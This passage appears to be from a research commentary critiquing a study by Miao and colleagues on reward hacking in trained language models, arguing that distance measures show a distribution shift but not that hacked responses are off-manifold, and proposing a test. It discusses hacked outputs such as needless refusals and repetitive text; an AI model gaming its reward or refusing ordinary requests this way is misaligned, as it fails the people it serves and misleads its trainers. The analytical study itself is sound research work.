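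Miao and colleagues' evidence therefore supports a change of distribution, but doesn't show that hacked responses are off-manifold. They compared each response with an average and a covariance matrix rather than fitting a curve or surface. They also removed the most extreme original responses before computing the proportion of outliers, to make the rest look more like a bell curve, which could have hidden a more complicated shape.

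The method used to identify hacking supports the same conclusion. A needless refusal is ordinary text that would be a good answer to a different question. A repetitive response is also likely to differ from the original model's responses on almost any set of measurements. However, the policies' normal responses stayed close to the original model's, so the distance doesn't just reflect how long training has run.

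Researchers could test the off-manifold explanation by collecting a much wider range of ordinary text, including appropriate refusals, repetitive song lyrics and answers to unrelated questions. If hacked responses have close neighbours in that collection, they are ordinary text used in the wrong context. If they are far from all of it, and further from it than unhacked responses with the same Mahalanobis distance, the off-manifold explanation would have some support.
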